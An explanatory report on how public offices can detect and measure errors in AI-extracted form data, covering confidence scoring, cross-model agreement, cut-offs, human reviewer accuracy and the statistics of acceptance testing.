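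High agreement can be badly misleading on hard tasks. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) collected 265,000 answers to difficult science and mathematics questions. In one set of results on the science questions, models gave the same answer about 80% of the time or more in 77% of cases, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. Copying a date from a form is much easier, so consistent answers should be wrong far less often, but a confusing form can still lead a model to repeat the same wrong answer.

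### Agreement between different models

Using a second model from another company seems safer, since it may not make the same mistakes. Suppose two models each get 200 of 10,000 fields wrong. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on only about four fields, and they may give different wrong values even there, so nearly every error will show up as a disagreement. But if the models share half of their errors, with the same wrong value each time, they will agree on 100 wrong values.

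Models share many errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the correct answer was often outvoted.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found, in other tests, that related models tended to share errors, as did accurate models from different companies. So agreement between two strong models may be weaker evidence than it seems.

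Multiple-choice questions somewhat exaggerate how often two models give the same wrong answer, because there are only a few wrong answers to choose from. Two models that misread a smudged amount could produce many different numbers. Extracting the rent from a lease that lists one rent and one deposit is closer to a multiple-choice question, since the deposit is the obvious wrong answer for both models.

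Different kinds of evidence can help more than additional opinions. Jin and colleagues combined the model's stated confidence with three groups of signals: whether the text is legible and matches an OCR reading, whether the value is where that field normally appears, and whether it passes the fixed checks. To check position, their software finds similar past pages and compares how far the value is from its nearest label, but it ignores the label's wording. If Tavares's lease prints "Deposit: 900" and "Rent: 742.50" in the same way, this signal could miss the error when a model extracts the deposit as the rent.

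The combined score raised the AUROC to between 0.91 and 0.99. Adding agreement with a second model changed the AUROC by less than 0.02. The position signals accounted for about half of the combined score's decisions. An office with many copies of a few standard forms could therefore benefit a lot from this method, while one that receives letters in many different layouts would have fewer similar pages to compare.

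Kumar's system reads the document in two ways to get different evidence. It looks for each field in the schema in one request, and lists what the document contains, without starting from a particular field, in the other. The resulting score had an AUROC of 0.93 on invoices where 26% of extractions were wrong.

### How CONSTRUCT scores a record

CONSTRUCT, the scoring method from Cleanlab, asks a language model to grade the finished record. It needs no token probabilities, past documents or training, so an office can use it with any model. The grader receives the original instructions, the document, the schema and the record, in five separate requests that run at the same time:

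1. Argue why the record might be wrong, then score the whole record from 0 to 100.
2. Score each field from 0 to 100. A value that the grader can't verify may get no more than 50.
3. Rate each field on a five-step scale from "Certain" to "Likely Incorrect".
4. List the fields that seem wrong, then score the whole record from 0 to 100.
5. Assess the evidence for each field, list the doubtful ones, then rate the whole record from 0 to 10.

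Requests to the grader differ because each approach has a weakness. According to Goh and Mueller, a grader that judges only the whole record tends to miss mistakes in some fields. Asking for a score for every field makes the grader consider each one but divides its attention among them.

The software converts all the answers to a scale from 0 to 1. In requests 4 and 5, a field on the list gets 0.1 and any other field gets 0.9. A field's final score is the average of its four scores from requests 2 to 5. A field that the grader fully accepts every time gets 0.95, the average of 1, 1, 0.9 and 0.9.

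The record as a whole also needs a score. Requests 1, 4 and 5 provide one directly. For requests 2 and 3, the software combines the $n$ field scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ into a harmonic mean:

$$\text{record score} = \frac{n}{\frac{1}{s_1} + \frac{1}{s_2} + \dots + \frac{1}{s_n}}$$

The final record score is the ordinary average of these five numbers.

The harmonic mean is useful here because one wrong field makes the whole record wrong. Suppose the grader gives four of Tavares's fields 0.95 and the invented 0 for children 0.05. The ordinary average is 0.77, which looks acceptable, but the harmonic mean is 0.21 because a very low score has a large effect on it.

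This effect weakens on long forms. If 55 fields score 0.95 and one scores 0.05, the harmonic mean is still 0.72. An office with long forms would do better to sort by individual field scores.

### How well CONSTRUCT works

Goh and Mueller tested CONSTRUCT on Cleanlab's four datasets, using GPT-4.1 mini to grade output from five models. Its record scores had the highest AUROC on every dataset and for every model. Average token probabilities worked well for some models and badly for others, and grading the record with a single request was only moderately useful.

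For individual fields, the method that came closest to CONSTRUCT used a separate grading request for each field, so a 56-field form would need 56 requests. CONSTRUCT performed better with five requests in total. Removing any one of the five lowered the overall AUROC by 3% to 6%, and adding more raised it by less than 1%.

In the printed examples, the grader gave 0.05 to "sex" as a person's sex in the message about a seminar, and 0.25 to the insured object that the model had invented. It also gave 0.05 to the empty company field in the sentence about Crestview, an omission that a fixed check would have missed. But it gave 0.75 to the wrong direction "NE Northeast", so a cut-off of 0.5 would have accepted it.

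Error detection will probably work less well in an office. All four datasets contain clean text. If OCR misreads Tavares's rent as 142.50 and the grader receives the same OCR text, it will confirm the wrong figure. CONSTRUCT also gives a long list only one score, so a low score for a table of 1,000 rows doesn't show which row to check.

The comparison may also be too favourable to CONSTRUCT. The competing graders are told to assess helpfulness, depth and creativity as well as accuracy, while CONSTRUCT is told to look specifically for mistakes. Part of its lead may come from better instructions rather than from combining five requests. A fairer test would tell the competing graders to focus on mistakes too.

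Cleanlab sells this method in a product called the Trustworthy Language Model. In their post for the company, Goh and Mueller advertise "25% greater precision/recall" than the alternatives, and suggest that people could handle the 1% to 5% of cases that are untrustworthy while software handles the rest. That suggestion looks optimistic given Cleanlab's own results, in which even the best model got 23% of records wrong on its best dataset. Reviewing 5% of records would have missed most of the wrong ones. The code is public, so someone without a commercial interest could repeat the comparison.

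### Choosing a cut-off

An office has to decide from the scores which fields people should check. Suppose 10,000 extracted fields contain 200 errors, or 2%. Staff check the 500 fields with the lowest scores, which contain 150 of the errors. If they correct all 150, the other 9,500 fields still contain 50 errors, or about 0.5%.

| | Fields | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fields | 10,000 | 200 | 2% |
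| Sent to staff | 500 | 150 | 30% |
| Accepted without review | 9,500 | 50 | 0.5% |

If the office had picked the 500 fields at random, it would have found about ten errors and missed 190. By using the score to choose them, it finds 15 times as many errors with the same amount of work. But if each form has 20 fields, there are 500 forms, and the remaining 50 errors could affect up to one form in ten.

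No score can reduce the work below a certain minimum. If $e$ is the error rate before review and $t$ is the highest acceptable rate among the fields nobody reviews, Kotte shows that the share sent to review must be at least

$$\frac{e - t}{1 - t}$$

With an error rate of 2% and a target of 0.5%, staff have to check at least about 1.5% of the fields, or 150. They could stop there only if the score placed 150 errors at the very bottom of the list. In practice, many correct values also have low scores, so the office in the example has to check 500. If the model got 10% of fields wrong, staff would have to check at least 955 to meet the same target, however good the score was.

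### Guaranteed error rates

Several recent studies try to guarantee a limit on the error rate among accepted fields. The general method, conformal risk control, starts with documents for which people have recorded the correct values. Software tries different cut-offs on these documents and picks one that keeps the error rate below a target, with a margin for chance. The guarantee holds only if future documents resemble the ones used to choose the cut-off.

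The error targets published so far are loose for official records. Jin and colleagues set a target of no more than 10% errors, which allows up to 100 wrong values in every 1,000 that nobody checks. At that target, they could accept 49% to 72% of fields without review, but at most 7% when they relied on the models' stated confidence or repeated runs.

In a test on the receipts with a 10% target, Gurram also found it hard to keep the error rate within the promised limit. Errors cluster within documents, so the checked fields provided only about as much evidence as half as many independent fields would. Training the score and choosing the cut-off on the same documents produced an average error rate of 12.7%, and the rate exceeded the target in 38 of 40 random divisions of the data. Using different documents for the two steps lowered the average to 9.2%.

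The strictest version, which treats whole documents as the unit of evidence, accepted only 6% of the fields. A less strict version accepted 32% with an average error rate of 9.6%, but its error rate exceeded the target in nearly half of the divisions, so an office that chose its cut-off this way would have had almost an even chance of missing its target.

When three people checked fields that the less strict version had accepted, they found only 1.3% wrong. The automatic scoring had counted some correct values as errors, which made the cut-off stricter than necessary. Mistakes in the ground truth can lead an office to review far more fields than it needs to.

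### Why a cut-off doesn't transfer

A confidence score of 0.99 can correspond to different levels of accuracy on different documents. *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains* (Shrestha and Kim, 2026) found that GPT-4.1 was more accurate than its token probabilities suggested on most parts of US drug labels, but less accurate than they suggested on radiology reports.

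An average over a whole document can hide this too. Only 2.3% of the values from the drug labels were wrong, so a single cut-off meant to keep errors below 5% accepted every value. But in the section on use in children, about 26% were wrong, and no cut-off could bring that section below 5%. A benefits office could have the same problem if names and dates are nearly always right but rents are not, so it needs to check the error rate for each important field separately.

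The same cut-off can give different results even for documents of the same type from the same district. In the Bangladeshi test, the share of index pages that passed the 0.99 cut-off ranged from 17% to 88% between villages. In five of the 15 villages, fewer than 99% of the pages that passed were fully correct. When the researchers picked the lowest cut-off that reached 99% in one group of villages and applied it to another group, accuracy was 98.7%. They recommend starting each new village with a stricter cut-off and checking some of the accepted pages.

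The problem is much worse when the documents change completely. Kotte chose cut-offs on one dataset and applied them to another in 16 tests of finding names and answering questions. The error rate exceeded the 10% target in 14. This is an extreme case, because the models got at least 40% wrong on the new data. But a cut-off chosen on a vendor's invoices could still be quite wrong for handwritten benefit claims.

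What a score means also depends on the model. On the radiology reports, GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick had almost the same F1, 0.83 and 0.84. Yet with a target of at most 10% errors among accepted values, Shrestha and Kim had to send 59.3% of GPT-4.1's extractions to review and only 19.6% of Llama's, because Llama's scores separated correct extractions from incorrect ones more clearly. Both models also missed the target on the test data, where 12% to 13% of the accepted values were wrong.

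Suppose the office in the 10,000-field example switches to a newer model and keeps its old cut-off. The new model makes only 150 errors instead of 200, but it gives every field a higher score. Now only 100 fields fall below the cut-off, and they contain 40 errors. The other 9,900 fields contain 110 errors, more than twice as many as before. The change looks like an improvement because the staff have less to check and the model is more accurate. The office would discover the problem only by checking a sample of the fields that scored above the cut-off.

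## Do human reviewers catch the errors?

Fixed checks and confidence scores can only direct staff to doubtful fields. Staff must then find and correct the errors, and how many they correct varies because people also make mistakes with data.

### How often people get data wrong

*Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) pooled most of the error rates from 93 medical papers published between 1978 and 2008.

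| How the data reached the database | Errors per 10,000 fields | Range across studies |
|---|---|---|
| A person found the values in medical records | 657 | 70–2,784 |
| Software read scanned forms | 74 | 2–358 |
| One person typed from a form | 29 | 4–650 |
| Two people typed from the form separately, and a third settled differences | 14 | 4–33 |

People made over 20 times as many errors when they searched a file for a value as when they copied it from a labelled box. A model that gets 2% of fields wrong (200 in 10,000) would therefore be much worse than a typist on a simple form, but better than the average person searching a long file.

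These figures are rough because few of the studies were controlled experiments, and different rules for counting errors can change a rate by a factor of two or more. Garza and colleagues also suspect that teams with low error rates were more likely to publish them.

Error rates can vary greatly even within one project. In *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa*, staff at four sites entered all their data twice. The two entries differed for 0.015% of values at the best site and 2.12% at the worst. At the worst site, records with any errors averaged about 33 each, so the errors may have affected whole pages. An office that wants to compare a model with its clerks therefore has to measure its own clerks' error rate.

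### Why two entries are better than one check

Most offices check extracted data by having someone compare it with the page. In data-entry experiments cited in *Unreliable numbers*, this visual checking resulted in 30 times more errors than double entry, in which the data is typed twice and software compares the results. Double entry also works better than reading the values aloud, according to research cited in *An in-depth report of quality control on Kato-Katz and data entry*. The advantage holds for clerks of any skill level, even when the same person types everything twice.

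Typing the data a second time catches more errors than checking it by eye, mainly because it is less vulnerable to lapses in attention. Suppose the database gives Tavares's rent as 724.50 and his form says 742.50. A tired checker might see the same digits in both and approve the record. A second typist who hasn't seen the stored value will probably type 742.50, and the software will flag the difference. Even if the typist mistakenly enters 743.50, the values still differ, so someone has to look at the form again.

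Double entry works less well when both people have the same reason to make a mistake. If two typists each got 29 fields in 10,000 wrong and their errors were independent, both would get the same field wrong less than once in 100,000 fields. The pooled error rate for double entry is 14 in 10,000, more than 150 times as high. A smudged digit can mislead both typists, and the person who settles a disagreement can choose the wrong value.

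### People checking a machine's values

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested how well people check extracted values. They showed 2,784 people tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a value that an AI had supposedly extracted, and asked them to accept the value or mark it as wrong. The researchers had prepared the values themselves and planted errors of the kinds that language models had made on similar tables.

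| Planted error | Similar error in Tavares's file | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 724.50 instead of 742.50 | 82% |
| Value from another cell of the table | The deposit in the rent field | about 77% |
| Value that breaks a rule in the instructions | A rent that includes heating | 31% |

Reviewers can also add errors by rejecting correct values. For one table, the suggested value was correct, but recognizing this required knowing the accounting rules. Only 21% of participants accepted the value, although they could have looked up the rules at the bottom of every screen.

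Half of the participants had to type the right value whenever they rejected one. They missed more errors than the others, probably because approving a value was less work. Beck and colleagues therefore suggest having one group judge the values and another correct them. But the participants who had to type corrections also rejected fewer correct values, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%). Splitting the work makes most sense where missing an error is much worse than checking a correct value twice.

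A bonus for the most accurate 10% of reviewers made no difference, but people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it.

The participants were paid online workers with no stake in the result, and trained staff may do better. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, and four that didn't. Those four all tested experts on tasks from their own work, and the studies of that kind that did find the bias found much weaker evidence of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise concludes that the strength of the bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and who is accountable.

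Expertise doesn't remove the problem, though, as more than half of the faulty blood pressure summaries still led VA staff to a wrong decision.

### Missing values, rare errors and highlighted text

Omissions are harder to notice than wrong values because the reviewer has nothing to compare with the page. *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021) tested this with 18 clinicians who marked and labeled passages in text. When software had already annotated the text, the clinicians corrected wrong labels but added fewer of the passages it had missed. They believed they had been thorough. Those who were better at the task were no less likely to trust the software too much.

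People also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), the share of targets that people missed rose as targets became less common. In one experiment, people missed more than half of the targets when 10% of the items were targets.

Combining several people's judgements didn't reduce the misses in that case. If three reviewers each independently miss 55% of errors, a majority vote misses 57%. If an office instead took a second look whenever any one of the three objected, it would miss only 17%, but it would also have more false alarms.

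This is another reason to have staff review the fields with the lowest confidence scores. In the earlier example of 10,000 fields, about one in three fields sent to reviewers would contain an error, compared with one in 190 of those accepted without review. Someone spot-checking the accepted fields would see so few errors that they could easily stop checking carefully. Reviewers may also catch a smaller share of errors as models improve and errors become rarer.

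Reviewers probably catch fewer errors under time pressure. Beck and colleagues cite research in which people stayed closer to an AI's suggestion when they had less time to decide. In their own experiment, the time people took had almost no correlation with accuracy, but slower participants missed fewer errors after the researchers adjusted for age, attitudes and other factors.

*HoT* (2025), a study of language models that highlight the facts in the source text behind their answers, found that the highlights helped people check answers faster. It also cites earlier work in which good highlights reduced effort but poor ones made people less accurate.

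In extraction, a highlight can mislead reviewers when the model has chosen the wrong value. If the model enters Tavares's deposit as his rent, the software will highlight "900" in the lease, and the reviewer will see that it matches the field. Highlighting the whole sentence, including the word "deposit", would make the mistake easier to see. Santa Clara's reviewers have less of this problem because they read a whole clause and judge what it means.

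### How many errors remain after review

The 10,000-field example assumed that staff would correct all 150 errors sent to them. If they catch 80%, 30 remain. Adding the 50 errors in fields that nobody reviewed gives a total of 80, or 0.8% of all fields.

| Share of the 150 errors caught | Missed by reviewers | Never reviewed | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 50 | 0.5% |
| 80% | 30 | 50 | 0.8% |
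| 63% | 55 | 50 | 1.05% |
| 50% | 75 | 50 | 1.25% |

A catch rate of 80% is plausible but not cautious. Garza and colleagues cite error rates of 16.4% to 30% for human inspection in other fields. The 63% row applies if the 150 errors are an equal mix of wrong digits, misplaced values and broken rules, and staff catch each kind as often as participants did in Beck and colleagues' experiment.

Reviewers who catch 80% of the errors they see could still bring the final rate down to 0.5%, but only if the software sent them 188 of the 200 errors instead of 150. The table also leaves out errors that reviewers introduce. If they wrongly changed 2% of the 350 correct values they reviewed, they would add seven errors.

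### Trials of models with human verification

Some of the best evidence on the whole process, from extraction to human checking, comes from medical evidence reviews, in which researchers extract the same facts from every published study of a treatment. *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) compared data extracted by Claude and verified by a person with data extracted and verified entirely by people, in six ongoing reviews. Assessors who didn't know which method had produced a result judged the differences.

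| | Claude, then a person | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Items wrong or missing | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Recorded values that were right | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| Values in the study that were found | 89.4% | 86.5% |

The results cover 9,341 items from 63 studies. When people checked Claude's work, the results were at least as accurate as fully human work, and the process saved a median of 41 minutes per study. The difference in major errors could be chance. With both methods, most of the remaining errors were omissions, which fits the finding that clinicians added few of the passages their software had missed. But the trial compared finished results, so it doesn't show what share of Claude's mistakes the reviewers caught.

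The finding about omissions probably applies to official files too, but the accuracy figures may not. Published medical studies are cleanly printed, and the reviewers know the subject and roughly what each paper should contain. A benefits clerk may have only a few minutes to check a faint scan. The trial also used old versions of Claude (2.1, 3 Opus and 3.5 Sonnet).

A similar trial with Claude Sonnet 4.6 will cover 100 medical studies, according to *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026), a protocol published in June. The assessor will check only the items on which the two methods disagree, so mistakes that both methods make will not count as errors.

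Public policy documents are harder because filling in many of the fields requires interpretation. Ghasri, Liddle and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Validity and Utility of LLM-Supported Qualitative Analysis of Statutory Policy*, had three chatbots answer 41 questions about each of five regional plans from England's National Health Service. Two researchers answered the same questions separately and then agreed on their answers. Grok matched or beat the researchers on 83.4% of the 205 answers, ChatGPT on 54.5% and Claude on 37.1%.

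The scoring was generous to the chatbots, counting partial agreement in their favour, as well as cases where only the chatbot had found relevant evidence. Some of that credit was deserved, because the researchers checked the extra evidence and found nothing invented. Even so, a reviewer would have had to fix about 129 of Claude's answers and about 34 of Grok's.

The chatbots took five to seven minutes per plan and the researchers about six hours. The real saving would be smaller, because the chatbots' time doesn't include checking the answers. A reviewer looking for omissions would have to read much of the plan.

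### Why counting corrections makes a system look better

An office that already has reviewers might measure a model's accuracy by counting the values they change, but that count leaves out the errors they miss. If a model gets 2% of fields wrong and reviewers are shown every field, catching 80% of the errors gives a measured error rate of 1.6%. Catching half gives 1%, and approving everything unread gives 0%. In the 10,000-field example, staff would make 120 corrections, giving a measured error rate of 1.2% when the true rate is 2%.

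An office can avoid depending on such counts by also testing the model against answers from people who haven't seen its output. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) describes how the UK government tested one of its tools both ways. CAT finds common themes in the public's written replies to consultations and records which replies mention each theme. In the blind test, people analysed the replies without seeing CAT's results. In the live test, reviewers started from CAT's results and changed whatever they disagreed with.

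| | Blind test | Live test |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people's themes that CAT found | 75% | 90% |
| F1 for matching themes to replies | 0.75 | 0.93 |

The department warns that the live test carries a risk of anchoring bias, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. But anchoring doesn't explain the whole gap, because the two tests mostly used different consultations. Some of the blind test's ground truth also came from researchers working with online workers. On the three questions in the blind test that the department's own researchers had analysed, the average F1 for matching was 0.82, much closer to the live score.

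One consultation was in both theme-finding tests, which allows a better comparison. CAT found about 75% of people's themes in the blind test and 84% in the live one. The share of CAT's themes that matched the human list rose more, from about 60% to 89%. People may readily accept a theme shown on screen that they would not have thought of themselves, which would make the live score too high. But some of those themes were probably real ones that the blind analysts had missed, so the blind score may be too low.

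The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) covers a similar tool from the team that built Extract, but all its reviewers saw the tool's answer first. They spent a median of 19 seconds per reply and left 73% of replies unchanged. The F1 score was 0.816 between the tool and a reviewer, and 0.710 between two reviewers. The team concludes that the tool is at least as good as a human process.

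That conclusion doesn't follow from the comparison. When two people each edit a copy of the same draft, their versions will often differ more from each other than from the draft. If each reviewer independently left 73% of replies unchanged, and no two edits were the same, they would agree on 53% of replies. They agreed on 65%. Comparing the tool with people would require some reviewers to start without its answers.

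In the same evaluation, the results on omissions were more encouraging. Reviewers added 19,047 themes and removed 6,498, whereas the clinicians had been reluctant to add anything. This may be because Consult's reviewers only had to tick a box in a list. An extraction screen could likewise show each empty field and make the reviewer confirm that the document has no value for it.

### Blind re-entry, rotation and planted errors

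An office can get some of the benefit of double entry by having a clerk enter the values without seeing the model's output, then using software to compare the two. In *A Nationwide Evaluation of the Prevalence of Human Papillomavirus in Brazil*, health workers typed in questionnaires, and a technical team scanned the same forms with software that reads marked answers. At the first comparison, 2.67% of answers differed, and staff resolved the differences by checking the paper forms.

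Language models can fill this role too. In *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction*, 92.4% of the model's answers were correct or satisfactory and 5.2% were false. False answers were more common when the study didn't report the item. If a clerk left that field blank, comparing the two entries would expose the model's invented value. But if the clerk and the model both wrongly count heating as rent, their amounts will match and the error will go unnoticed.

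Retyping every field would cancel most of the time saved, so blind re-entry makes sense mainly for fields that affect money or rights, or for the 500 fields with low scores. Another language model is a poor substitute for the clerk if it sees the finished record. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)*, the model that approved every swapped entry also missed nine of ten wrong publication dates and three of four passages of random text.

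There is little evidence on rotating reviewers. *Double–blind control of the data manager doesn't have any impact* is the closest study. Blind checks on the data manager's work didn't significantly reduce mistakes in later phases. Mistakes were more common in the last fields of a form, which suggests that fatigue or boredom plays a part, so shorter sessions or a varied order of fields might help. Rotation would at least stop one weak reviewer from handling every document of the same type.

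An office can estimate how many errors its reviewers miss by planting known errors, also called seeded errors, among the fields they check. Suppose it adds 50 fields with planted errors to 500 ordinary ones, and reviewers catch 40 of the 50, or 80%. If they also correct 120 real errors, the 500 fields probably contained about 150 (120 divided by 0.8), and about 30 remain. With only 50 planted errors, the true catch rate could be from 67% to 89%, so between about 15 and 60 real errors could remain.

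Beck and colleagues suggest placing such checks throughout the work rather than only at the start. Planted errors also make errors more common, which may help reviewers stay alert but could increase false alarms. The software has to restore the correct values before it saves the records. The planted errors need to resemble the model's real ones. If the office plants only swapped digits, its reviewers may catch 82% of them and still miss most of the rents that wrongly include heating.

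## How much testing justifies trust?

Before an office relies on a system, it can run an acceptance test. People record the correct values for a sample of the office's own documents, the system processes the same documents, and the office checks whether the system's accuracy meets a standard it set beforehand.

Published benchmarks are a poor substitute for testing on an office's own forms. In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues used a language model, with expert checks, to review 1,304 papers on benchmarks for AI agents. None met all six of their criteria for public-sector use, such as realistic tasks and figures on cost and fairness. Agents do more than extract data, but an extraction benchmark has the same limits for an office whose forms it doesn't contain.

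### From the form to the pass mark

The office starts by defining each field in writing. It then ranks the fields by the harm an error would do and sets a stricter limit where the harm is greater. For Tavares's form, the result might look like this:

| Field | Written definition | Harm if wrong | Highest acceptable error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly rent | Amount due each month, without heating or deposit | Wrong payment | 0.5% |
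| Number of children | Number in the box, or null if the box is empty | Wrong payment | 0.5% |
| Date of birth | Date as written, day before month | Match with the wrong person | 1% |
| Name | Exact spelling on the form | Lost or duplicate record | 1% |
| Signing date | Date next to the signature | Usually a short delay | 2% |

*Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* (Boban, 2025), a framework for testers across the UK government, recommends more testing where errors could do more harm, and writing down the targets at the planning stage. Boban calls the framework "not a checklist or a rigid standard". It sets no sample sizes or accuracy levels, so each department has to choose its own.

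Next, the office groups its real files by document type and age, and draws a random sample from each group. For Extract, i.AI picked ten councils per document type to reflect England's regions and its mix of urban and rural areas. It then took 3% to 4% of each council's tree preservation orders, spread across their start dates, according to its *Extract evaluation*.

Two people then label the sample independently, without seeing the system's output, and a third settles any differences. A single expert isn't enough, as a study by the US law firm Redgrave shows. In June 2026, the firm compared two ways of searching 45,004 documents from opioid litigation for those relevant to a legal request, using an expert's labels on 1,000 of them as the ground truth. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed the data and found that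 contract lawyers had rejected 34% of the documents the expert accepted, while the expert had rejected 61% of those the lawyers accepted. Deciding whether a document is relevant takes more judgement than copying a date, but extracting "rent without heating" also takes some judgement.

Pass marks have to be set before anyone sees the results. Boring Magic's *Leading AI product innovation on planning.data.gov.uk* (2026), an account by a strategist on the project, says that Extract's developers agreed targets for text, dates, shapes and location before they built anything, and that the tool beat all of them. But MHCLG Digital reports that the team replaced the location target, a fixed distance of 15 metres, during the experiment. The new target allowed the centre of an area to be off by 10% of the area's diameter, and 82% of boundaries met it.

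The new rule allows an error of 60 metres for a conservation area 600 metres across and 3 metres for a plot 30 metres wide. A relative limit makes sense for areas of such different sizes, but a team that changes a target after seeing results can easily pick one its system happens to meet. Neither account gives the share of boundaries within 15 metres. Testing the system against the new target on fresh documents would have removed the doubt.

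An office can also compare the system with its current process. *i.AI's approach to evaluation* (2025) points out that if people's answers are treated as 100% correct, no tool can outperform them. The post suggests non-inferiority testing, a method from medicine that aims to show that the new process is no worse than the old one by more than a set margin. If clerks and the system both get 2% of fields wrong, the office needs to check about 600 fields from each to have an 80% chance of showing that the system is at most 2 percentage points worse. For a margin of half a point, it needs about 9,700 from each.

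### Testing the whole process

A test of the model alone can miss errors that arise elsewhere in the system. For example, the tool for reviewing veterans' contracts cut the contracts short, which a test that gave the model full contracts would not have revealed. Boban therefore recommends also testing the data flows, other software and screens around the model.

A test should include the people who review the software's results, because an office that tests only the software won't find out how many correct results its staff discard. In Redgrave's study, a language model tool called aiR found 88% of the relevant documents, while a 24-person team using older ranking software found 64%. Cormack and Grossman object that the 88% was for software alone, whereas the 64% was measured after contract lawyers had thrown out documents they thought irrelevant. When the lawyers also had the final say on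 aiR's selection, its figure fell to 59.5%. Without the lawyers, the older software reached 97.2%, but it selected about three quarters of the collection. Cormack and Grossman developed a competing search method, so they have a stake in the comparison, but their objection is sound.

The office should also run the test several times, because Extract's drafts for some documents were good in one run and poor in the next. Running 100 documents three times shows how much the results vary, but it isn't equivalent to running 300 documents once, because it adds no new documents. The office should judge the system by a typical or poor run, not the best.

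At the end, Boban recommends a formal report that says whether the system is ready, ready with conditions, or not ready. If it is ready with conditions, the benefits office might accept names and dates from the system but have clerks retype every rent amount.

### What 300 correct fields prove

Suppose the office checks 300 rents and finds no errors. The true error rate could still be above zero, because a system that makes few errors can get through 300 fields by luck. If the rate is $p$ and errors are independent, the chance of this is

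$$(1-p)^{300}$$

If the error rate is 1%, the chance of finding no errors in 300 randomly chosen fields is about 5%. An office that checks 300 fields and finds no errors can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. For other sample sizes without errors, dividing 3 by the number of fields checked gives the approximate upper limit. To show that the error rate for rents is below the 0.5% limit, the office needs to check about 600 rents without finding an error.

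The limit rises quickly if errors turn up:

| Errors in 300 independent checks | Observed error rate | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| 6 | 2.0% | 3.9% |

Requiring a perfect score on a small sample also rejects many good systems. A system with a true error rate of 0.2% has a 45% chance of making at least one error in 300 fields. With 1,000 checks, the office can allow up to four errors and still show that the error rate is below 1%. The same system would pass that test about 95% of the time.

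These limits apply to each kind of field separately. If the 300 checks cover all five fields on 60 forms, only 60 of them are rents. If all 60 rents are correct, the limit for rents is about 5%.

The number of forms the fields come from also matters. Suppose the office checks ten forms with 30 fields each and finds no errors. Errors tend to cluster on the same forms, so after 29 correct fields on a form, the thirtieth adds little evidence. In the extreme case, where the fields on a form are either all right or all wrong, the office has made only ten independent checks, and up to 26% of forms could be bad.

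Real forms fall somewhere in between. Statisticians estimate the number of independent checks that a clustered sample is worth by dividing the number of fields by

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of fields checked per form and $\rho$ measures how strongly errors on the same form go together, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). In Gurram's test on shop receipts, with about 17 fields each, the fields were worth about half their number, which implies a $\rho$ of about 0.06. With that value, 300 correct fields support these limits:

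| Sample | Worth about | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 forms, 30 fields each | 110 independent checks | 2.7% |
| 50 forms, 6 fields each | 231 independent checks | 1.3% |
| 300 forms, 1 field each | 300 independent checks | 1.0% |

The office can't estimate how strongly errors cluster ($\rho$) from a sample with no errors, so it has to take $\rho$ from earlier tests or assume a cautious value. Checking a few fields on each of many forms is safer than checking every field on a few forms.

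### Rare document types

A random sample can easily miss a type of document that the system handles badly. In this invented example, the office holds 10,000 files:

| Document giving the rent | Files | Expected in a random sample of 300 | True error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard form | 9,000 | 270 | 1% |
| Landlord's letter | 900 | 27 | 4% |
| Handwritten lease | 100 | 3 | 20% |

If the sample contains three leases, the system has about an even chance of getting all three right. A sample of 100 files has a 37% chance of containing no leases.

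The office can instead check 100 files of each type, including every lease. To get the error rate for the whole collection, it then has to weight each type's rate by the number of files of that type. The plain average of the three rates is 8.3%, but the weighted average is about 1.5%. The separate rates are more useful than either average because they show that the office should process the forms automatically and give the leases to a clerk.

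### Sampling what the system discarded

Checking the values a system returns won't reveal the ones it left out. US litigation teams have dealt with this problem for years, because each side in a lawsuit has to hand over relevant documents from collections too large to read. After software has sorted the collection, a lawyer reads a random sample of the discarded documents. The share of the sample that is relevant is called the elusion rate.

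Testing has to include some of the discarded documents. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove that checking only the selected items cannot put a useful limit on the number missed. They also prove that the necessary sample grows in proportion to $N_0/m$, where $N_0$ is the number of discarded items and $m$ is the number of misses to rule out. If the sample contains no misses, about $3N_0/m$ items are enough for 95% confidence. Suppose the benefits office's software discards 40,000 pages as containing no rent. Reading 300 of them without finding a rent rules out 400 or more misses. Ruling out 40 or more takes about 3,000 pages.

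A system can have a low elusion rate and still miss a large share of the relevant items. In one of Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's examples, 1% of all items are relevant and an audit shows that the missed ones make up at most 0.5% of the collection, so the system may have missed half of the relevant items.

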